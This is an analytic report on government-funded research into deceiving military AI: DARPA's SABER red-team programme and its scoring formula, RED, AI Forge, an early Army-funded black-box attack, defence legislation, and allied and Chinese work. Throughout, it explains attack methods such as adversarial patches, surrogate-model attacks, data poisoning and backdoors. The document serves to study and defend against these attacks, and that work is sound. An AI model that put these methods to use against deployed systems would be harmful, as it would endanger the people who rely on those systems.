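Contracted companies build the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and military specialists, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other groups already working for DARPA or the government supply the vehicles and drones and act as the defenders, or blue team.

The government team that helps to develop SABER's attacks also measures the results, and the programme's score measures how effective the team's own red team is. This gives the evaluators some reason to make choices that raise the score where the rules leave room for judgement. In GARD, DARPA had kept the people who built defences apart from those who evaluated them.

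DARPA's call says the red team must gain access itself, with no model weights, database passwords or preinstalled sensor backdoors provided before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", in which the attacker presumably cannot even query the model. Both can be true if the team starts as an outsider and later repeats attacks with more information.

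This comparison could be the most useful part of the programme. If a patch slows a vehicle by 40% when the team has the model's weights and by 5% when it does not, keeping the weights secret is an effective defence. If the figures are 40% and 35%, secrecy offers little protection, and the owner needs a more robust model.

Even at the lowest level, the team will know more than many opponents, because DARPA promised its companies general information about the target and said it might provide a substitute system to practise on. But SABER's team has months, while a state intelligence service could spend years stealing the details.

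When a bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely train on any poisoned data the red team planted, DARPA gave no guarantee but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Without that guarantee, the test is more realistic than most poisoning experiments, which put the bad data straight into the training set. DARPA also plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are, since a person will supervise the systems and might notice an obvious attack.

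### A vehicle that slows down and drones that fail

SABER has two exercises, each lasting nine months. Both use systems that could be in service within one to three years.

| | Ground vehicle | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' aim | Cross country to a set destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Attackers' aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the share of missions that succeed |
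| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Colour camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Approach | Mostly along predictable paths | From any direction |
| Planned location | West Coast, probably Seattle | East Coast, probably West Point |

Speed is a sensible measure for the ground vehicle because an attack may slow it down without causing a crash or a single obviously wrong label, and a long enough delay can lose a battle. The vehicle's perception software works out where it is, labels the terrain and builds a three-dimensional map. Other software then estimates which ground is passable and how certain that estimate is, and plans a route. If an attack makes the software less certain about the ground ahead, the vehicle may slow down.

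The drones carry AI so that they can finish a mission when jamming cuts the link to their operator. This makes them more dependent on their cameras, and because they have only one or two kinds of sensor, there is less other data to contradict a deception. But a patch is harder to place for a drone than for a truck. A truck has to follow passable ground, so the attacker can guess its route, while a drone may never fly past the patch.

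DARPA has not publicly named the vehicle. One bidder asked a question that assumed it came from RACER, DARPA's programme on self-driving off-road vehicles, and DARPA answered without confirming or correcting this. RACER would be a natural choice, because its software can drive any vehicle that has suitable sensors, without GPS or a map prepared in advance (Daigle 2026, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*). In one exercise at Fort Knox, four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies and fired a simulated rocket, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. They moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve each shot. DARPA planned more tests with soldiers, so vehicles of this kind may reach units before anyone outside the government learns how they performed in SABER.

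Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which sets a baseline, and uses the companies' new tools in the other three. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team can assess the systems better with the new tools than without them.

### The effectiveness score

DARPA measures the red team with a single number:

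score = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 18 km/h under attack, P is 0.9. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA will scale both to values between 0 and 1 after the baseline experiment. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and set how much each quantity counts. A strong attack greatly reduces performance and takes little time or money, so the sum is small and the score is high.

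DARPA expects the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. A 40% rise requires the weighted sum to fall by about 29%, because 1/1.4 is about 0.71.

If the three weights are equal and the baseline attack has P = 0.9 and T = C = 0.6, the sum is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.7, which gives a score of 1.43. The 40% target is then 2.0. The table shows two ways to reach it and two extreme cases.

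| Attack | P | T | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| More damage, somewhat faster and cheaper | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| Same damage, twice as fast and half the cost | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| No damage, no time and no cost | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Vehicle stopped completely, at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |

The two attacks that score 2.0 would matter very differently to a commander. In one, the vehicle slows from 20 to 12 km/h, so a 10-kilometre trip takes 50 minutes instead of 30. In the other, it still averages 18 km/h and arrives about three minutes late, as it did at the baseline.

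The fourth attack consists of doing nothing, and it gets the highest score in the table. The evaluators would obviously not count it, but with equal weights the formula needs an extra rule to exclude it, such as a minimum amount of damage. Putting more weight on P would also help. With a = 0.8 and b = c = 0.1, the baseline sum is 0.84 and the target requires a sum of 0.6. Even an attack that took no time and cost nothing would then have to reduce P to 0.75. DARPA has not published the weights it will use, and says they may differ between the two exercises.

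### What a higher score would show

DARPA is right to count the time and cost of an attack, because one that takes less of either to do the same damage is a greater threat. If a patch that slows a vehicle by 10% costs $50,000 and takes a month to make, few opponents will bother. If it costs $500 and takes an afternoon, an enemy could put one at every bend in the road, and the small delays would add up.

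The score is less suited to DARPA's original question of how much risk fielded systems face. P measures that risk more directly, especially if the evaluators report it separately for each level of access. Bastian's presentation calls the reciprocal of the score a proxy for security risk. But the reciprocal is the weighted sum, which falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when the attack in the example improves, so it would show risk falling when it should show risk rising.

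The presentation has a similar slip for the drone exercise, where it defines P as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. If drones normally succeed in 80% of missions and an attack makes every mission fail, P would be 1.25, and the red team's score would get worse. DARPA's written call compares the same measure with and without the attack, so P would be zero in this example.

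The result also depends on the maximum time the evaluators set. A 60-hour attack has T = 0.6 if the maximum is 100 hours, but T = 0.3 if it is 200 hours. Scores from the ground and air exercises will therefore not be comparable, and neither will scores from later programmes that set other limits.

The score could also rise for reasons unrelated to the new tools. By the ninth month, the red team will have watched the vehicle for three weeks and learned how it behaves. The ground tests are also meant to move to increasingly difficult terrain, where an attack that has little effect on a smooth track might have more. The evaluators could check for both effects by repeating the baseline attacks with the old tools in the final experiment, but the public plan doesn't mention doing so.

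Small samples are also a concern, mainly for the drones. If they completed 16 of 20 missions without interference and 12 of 20 under attack, P would be 0.75, but a drop that large would often arise by chance even if the attack had no effect. The ground exercise is less affected because speed varies continuously, so each run provides more information than a simple success or failure.

### Contracts and dates

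Three companies have announced or received contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total:

- BAE Systems received $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to the official award notice reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs because the research was too uncertain for a fixed price.
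- Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month. Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that more awards might follow.
- Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May. It leads the work on physical attacks, with a partner that specialises in autonomous systems, and will take part in the field tests.

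The sum is small compared with the roughly $85 million that GARD may have cost, but it excludes the government team and the groups that supply the vehicles. Interest in the work was high, with 51 bids listed in both the Lockheed Martin and BAE contract records, HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) and *HR001126CE030* (2026). Neither record shows which company is responsible for the combined toolkit.

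DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, so the programme began about three months late. DARPA's published timetable uses numbered months rather than calendar dates, so the dates below are inferred by counting February 2026 as month one.

| Stage | Programme months | Inferred dates | Inferred experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February to May 2026 | None |
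| Ground vehicle | 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 | June, August and November 2026; February 2027 |
| Drones | 14–22 | March to November 2027 | March, May, August and November 2027 |
| Final report and handover | 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 | None |

The BAE and Lockheed Martin contracts end on 31 January 2028, which fits this count. If the programme is on schedule, the red team has finished three of the four ground experiments, including the one with the 20% target. But the programme may be running late, because Kitware announced its contract only a month before the inferred start of the first exercise.

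### What secrecy means for outsiders

Neither DARPA nor the three companies had published any result from the ground exercise by early December 2026. This is not evidence that the attacks worked or failed, because the same restrictions would apply in either case. Everyone at the exercises needs at least a SECRET clearance, and the companies need DARPA's permission before they publish anything about the programme.

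There are good reasons for not publishing the details. A detailed report on how to stop an American vehicle would help an enemy, at least until engineers fixed the weakness. DARPA also told bidders that ways to attack enemy drones were in scope, and an enemy could prepare for those attacks if they were published.

SABER's secrecy removes the checks that made earlier programmes credible. Anyone can rerun GARD's Armory tests, and readers could see from the published results how much a defence's score depended on the choice of attack. TrojAI released thousands of models for other researchers to use. Outsiders may eventually learn only that SABER's red team met its 40% target, and not whether its attacks stopped a vehicle completely or made it arrive three minutes late.

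DARPA could also publish the average value of P at each level of access, the number of runs and the weights in the formula. Outsiders could then judge the result, and an enemy would not learn from these figures what to print or where to put it. The value of P might be sensitive for a named vehicle, but DARPA could withhold the name.

The programme's intended users are the people most likely to see the full results. They include the Pentagon's office for operational testing, US Cyber Command and an Army office that supplies equipment for training and tests. Bastian hopes to give them a software agent that studies a system's design and recommends which attacks to try, so that testers do not have to choose at random. This would make the skills of a small red team available to more testers, though an agent trained on one kind of truck and one kind of drone might recommend poor attacks on other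 systems.

The users will also have to arrange fixes for the vulnerabilities SABER finds. DARPA told bidders that it wanted SABER to assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams. Whoever owns the vehicle must then pay to retrain its model or add a sensor, and should test it again, because testing with an adversarial patch designed for the old model reveals little about the new one.

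DARPA barred foreign organisations from taking part in SABER, so an allied army that buys similar drones will have to run its own tests or persuade the US government to release the results. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* urges governments to share new attack techniques with their partners.

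## Other funders in the United States, Europe and China

Research on deceiving AI also gets public money from smaller DARPA projects, the US armed services, European governments and institutes linked to China's military. Most of these sponsors publish a single budget for AI or computer security, so the share spent on deception is hard to work out. The US Congress has begun to write AI security into defence law.

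### Tracing the tools behind an attack

DARPA's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) aimed to identify the software an attacker had used. DARPA invited proposals in July 2020 through a scheme for short exploratory projects, which usually pays a team up to $1 million for 18 months' work. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, also led RED, according to DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a note from the Pentagon's office for operational testing. DARPA's programme page, *RED*, covers both attacks on models and faked media meant to fool people.

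Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) describes a two-phase plan in which teams would first write algorithms to identify an attacker's tools, then build databases of those tools to help investigators work out who was responsible. In DARPA's example, someone secretly alters a video before an intelligence analyst sees it.

In 2022 Yifan Gong and colleagues, with money from RED, published a method for adversarial examples. They trained a network, D, to turn an altered image x′ back into an estimate of the original. Subtracting that estimate from the altered image leaves the attacker's change:

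estimated change = x′ − D(x′)

Ordinary noise-removal software is designed to make the restored picture resemble the original, but a faint adversarial change hardly affects the resemblance. Gong and colleagues therefore also required that the restored image get the same label as the original, and that the estimated change, when added to the original, produce the same wrong label as the attack.

The recovered change can indicate which method the attacker used. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, while a patch heavily alters only one area. But this is little help in identifying the attacker, since anyone can download the same attack from a public library such as ART.

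### University projects under AI Forge

In June 2026, about 18 months after TrojAI's research ended, DARPA and the US National Science Foundation announced a joint programme for university-led projects. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), researchers will get access to the models and computers of leading AI companies. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) puts expected funding at $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. The largest one-year grants would nearly match the $3.1 million that the University of Maryland received under GARD.

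Only part of this money will go to research on deception. The programme's research guide, also called *AI Forge* (2026), sets 15 problems, and five of them concern attacks:

- poisoned training data and backdoors
- attackers, including other AI systems, that probe a model repeatedly and adapt
- groups of AI agents in which an opponent has taken over some members
- models that keep learning while in use
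- tests reliable enough to support a decision to deploy a system

DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that data collected from the whole internet has not been poisoned. It notes that a small, constant number of files may be enough for an attack, as in the 250-document experiment. It therefore wants ways to limit how much any part of the data can influence a model.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who developed the strip-voting defence against patches, proposed one such method in 2020. A developer divides the training documents into groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote among the models. With 1,000 groups, an attacker's 250 documents can corrupt at most 250 models. If 751 models would have answered correctly without the attack, the correct answer still wins by at least 501 votes to 499. However, each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which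 is far too little for a good language model.

The guide states that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. Yet several documented poisonings of live systems, including Microsoft's Tay and Gmail's spam filter, affected models that kept learning from public input. Researchers who start from DARPA's position may find safer ways to update a model, but they have little reason to ask whether a weapon should learn in the field at all.

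IARPA opened BENGAL, a programme on the weaknesses of language models, while TrojAI was still running. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues urged organisations that use AI in critical roles to invest in further security research.

### Army money for an early black-box attack

The US Army, Navy and Air Force each have an office that gives grants to universities. Their grants often come under broader headings, such as computer security, but the acknowledgements in papers show some of the research they funded.

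In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues demonstrated one of the first practical attacks on models they could reach only over the internet. The Army Research Office and the Army Research Laboratory, where one of the researchers worked, supported the work. The team sent a small set of images to the target model and trained a surrogate on the labels it returned. They altered the images in the directions that most affected the surrogate's output, sent them to the target for new labels, and retrained the surrogate. After several rounds, they used the surrogate to compute adversarial examples and tried them on the target.

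The target, a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind, got 84% of these images wrong after 6,400 queries. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96% and 89% of the time. Handwritten digits are a very easy test, but the method needed no inside knowledge of the model, so it was more relevant to a real opponent than most attacks of the time.

### AI security in the defence acts

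Congress sets Pentagon policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on AI security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy that must cover model tampering, malicious prompts, jailbreaks, model theft and attacks through suppliers.

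U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it acquires from contractors and add them to its purchasing rules. The standards must cover the model's weights, its training data and the software that evaluates it. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning among the risks in section 1512, but the enacted text names it only in section 1513. Neither section names patches, decoys or false sensor signals. "Adversarial tampering" in section 1513 might include them, but officials who treat AI security as part of cybersecurity could easily overlook attacks that don't require access to a computer.

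Neither section sets aside money for research. For comparison, the administration's 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for a drone programme called Drone Dominance, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That is more than 600 times what GARD may have cost in total.

Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon protects its AI. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted three weeks before the deadline that the report was still due. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

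For 2027, the House of Representatives wants a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* defines an incident to include a near miss that could have caused significant harm. Nobody would have to prove that an opponent was responsible, which is sensible because an attack can look just like a malfunction. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship would probably qualify. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fixes were in place before using the system again. The bill would also protect people who report problems in good faith from retaliation.

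A committee amendment listed by the House Armed Services Committee proposed a three-year Army trial of software that monitors the security of data used by AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains sections on a strategy for "adversarial artificial intelligence" and on security standards for AI agents.

These provisions were still proposals in mid-November 2026. A vote to open debate in the Senate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 17 November, The Legal 500 reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, and called the act's prospects uncertain.

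### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024. TechRound reported £8.22 million (about $10 million) in government funding. That was slightly less than SABER's known contracts. The partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, several universities, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which carries out and commissions research for the Ministry of Defence. The announced sum covers the whole laboratory and does not show Dstl's share.

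Part of the money pays for training researchers. The University of Oxford planned a first group of ten doctoral students working on the security of AI and machine learning. The government hoped its investment would attract money from industry. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* describes how the government and the American firm Cisco jointly sponsored a call for small British companies. One subject of the call was how to run AI securely on equipment in critical infrastructure, away from a central data centre.

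NATO's Science and Technology Organization mostly coordinates research by scientists from member countries. Their own governments generally pay for the work, so the organization's central budget is a poor measure of what the allies spend on deceiving AI. The European Defence Fund gives grants, and has about €8 billion for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027. One of the first projects it chose, FaRADAI, deals with "frugal and robust" AI, which can learn from few examples and cope with difficult conditions, including bad weather, worn-out sensors and enemy deception.

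In 2020 researchers at TNO, an institute that works for the Dutch defence ministry, computed patches to hide large military equipment from software that searches drone footage. They tested different sizes, positions and numbers of patches on aircraft in aerial images. A patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could stop the software from detecting it. The researchers called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage, although RAND's later test with a Jeep suggests that their usefulness depends heavily on the camera and its altitude.

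### What Chinese papers and purchases reveal

In China, Jiawei Lian and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the country's defence industry, also published a method for hiding aircraft from aerial detectors in 2022. Their patches could also work when laid beside an aircraft, so the user would not have to paint or cover it. They reported that the patches cut a detector's average precision by up to 88% with white-box access and 85% with black-box access. Researchers at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science, the army's main research academy, helped develop another method that covers a vehicle's entire surface with a computed pattern, which works from more angles than a flat patch.

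These papers show that researchers with military links have the skill and interest to compute such patterns, but they are weak evidence that Chinese forces use the patterns. University researchers publish on popular subjects to advance their careers, and a secret project might produce no papers. A pattern that works on a public detector also has to work in different weather, at a distance and against infrared cameras, and has to fool a model that the pattern's designers have never seen. Similarly, TNO's paper doesn't show that the Dutch air force puts printed patches on its aircraft.

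Purchases are somewhat better evidence because an army that buys equipment probably intends to use it. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded over eight months of 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles or for analysing intelligence. They also saw signs of interest in jamming and blinding American sensor networks, which would disrupt AI by depriving it of data and would not require computing an input to deceive it. Public contracts also leave out secret purchases, and an army would be most likely to buy a weapon secretly if it stops working once the opponent knows about it.

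In 2024, Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 59 articles by Chinese military writers and found concerns about the trustworthiness of China's own military AI and its exposure to cyberattack. Chinese interest in adversarial patches could therefore stem as much from a wish to protect Chinese detectors as from a plan to fool American ones.

### A test tool that is also a weapon

A program that computes an adversarial patch to test an army's own drone can also compute one to stop an enemy's. The main difference is that an attacker usually cannot ask the owner for the model's weights, as a tester can. SABER's results at the lowest level of access to the model would therefore be the most useful to someone planning to attack a foreign drone.

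In a 2022 briefing published by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, Nathaniel Bastian, who now runs SABER, described adversarial attacks as countermeasures. They share the aims of traditional countermeasures, such as avoiding detection, but are built specifically to defeat AI. One example was "engineered graffiti", taken from the 2017 stop-sign experiment. The researchers had wanted to expose a weakness in road safety, but the military treated their method as a possible countermeasure.

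Defensive research can also help attackers. TrojAI's researchers needed attacks such as GRASP to find the limits of their detectors, but a saboteur could use GRASP to get a tampered model past a buyer's checks. Route Fifty reported that RED, besides its defensive purpose, would look for an opponent's weaknesses so that the United States could prepare a targeted response.

Sponsors limit what research teams may do mainly through contracts. GARD excluded new attacks and work on military systems, whereas SABER funds new attacks, and its organisers told bidders that they were not interested in defence. These limits apply to what a team builds with the sponsor's money, but not to what others do with a published method.

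### Openness and secrecy

In an announcement quoted by MeriTalk, Draper said GARD was "taking a page from cryptography", where outsiders help to improve a system by trying to break it. The history of adversarial defences supports the comparison. Inventors published many defences they believed worked, and outsiders then broke them. If those defences had not been published, a buyer might have installed one. Draper also told the Open Source Initiative that protecting only American products would achieve little, because software from different countries ends up in the same systems.

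The comparison with ciphers is limited because a classifier has no equivalent of a key. A well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a short secret key, which the user can change within seconds. If a published attack works on a classifier, the owner may have to collect new data, retrain the model and install it on every vehicle, which could take months. Cryptographers can also study a few standard ciphers for years, while armies keep changing their models.

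SABER is the clearest case for secrecy, since it attacks equipment that soldiers may soon use. If an owner needs six months to fix a flaw, and an opponent has a 10% chance of finding it unaided in that time, publishing the flaw at once would make its discovery almost certain. Publishing after the repair avoids most of that danger and lets the owners of similar models check their own. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, because an opponent keeps looking and the other owners never get a warning.

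A government may also want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it. Under the United States' Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for spying or attack. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on reviewing AI vulnerabilities under this process. The decision is harder for AI than for ordinary software because an attack that works on an opponent's detector may transfer to American ones, especially if both sides started from the same public model. Keeping the attack secret could therefore leave American forces exposed.

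DARPA has no single policy on sharing research results. AI Forge teams are expected to share theirs, preferably under open-source licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. This fits a division of work in which universities publish general methods and military testers keep results for particular weapons secret. TrojAI had public data and a leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues wrote that they had hoped to involve more outside researchers, which suggests that involving them takes more than making material public.

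### Whether defence money shapes the research

Critics say the field focuses too much on images and on attackers with perfect knowledge. Defence agencies have reason to focus on both, since they rely on cameras and expect capable opponents. GARD required every defence team to protect image classifiers, and images also dominated the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed.

With GARD, DARPA seems to have adopted researchers' existing interest in images and worst-case attacks more than it created that interest. Goodfellow and colleagues were at Google when they published the fast gradient sign method in 2014, five years before the programme began. Images suited researchers because large labelled collections were free and readers could see at a glance how little a picture had changed. Worst-case attacks suited those who wanted to prove that a defence worked.

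Funding acknowledgements also give mixed evidence about the influence of defence money. The stop-sign researchers thanked no defence agency, while the Army helped to pay for a black-box attack that assumed very little knowledge. Odin spent intelligence money on masks and moulded fingers, which are very different from gradient attacks. A few examples can't measure the overall influence, which would require counting sponsors and topics across a large sample of papers and comparing teams that won defence contracts with similar teams that did not.

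Sponsors probably have more influence through the tools and data they give away. Few universities could afford to train as many models as TrojAI did, so its collection lets researchers publish more easily on the kinds of backdoor IARPA chose to plant than on other kinds. ART and Armory may have a similar effect, because an attack already in the library takes much less work to test than a new one.

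DARPA openly seeks this kind of influence through AI Forge. It writes that its focus on security "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs, and argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Draper similarly told the Open Source Initiative that Silicon Valley had done little on defences because most of its products, such as film recommendations, were not critical to safety.

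Sponsors can also direct attention through the threats they describe. In the same interview, Draper said that malware makers had fooled an AI-based malware detector as early as 2017 and then attacked its customers, and gave this as one of the reasons for funding defences. The transcript calls the company "Syvance", presumably meaning Cylance. But the best-known attack on Cylance's product came from security researchers in 2019, and the public warning about it mentioned no criminal use. If Draper meant that case, the attack was a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal campaign.
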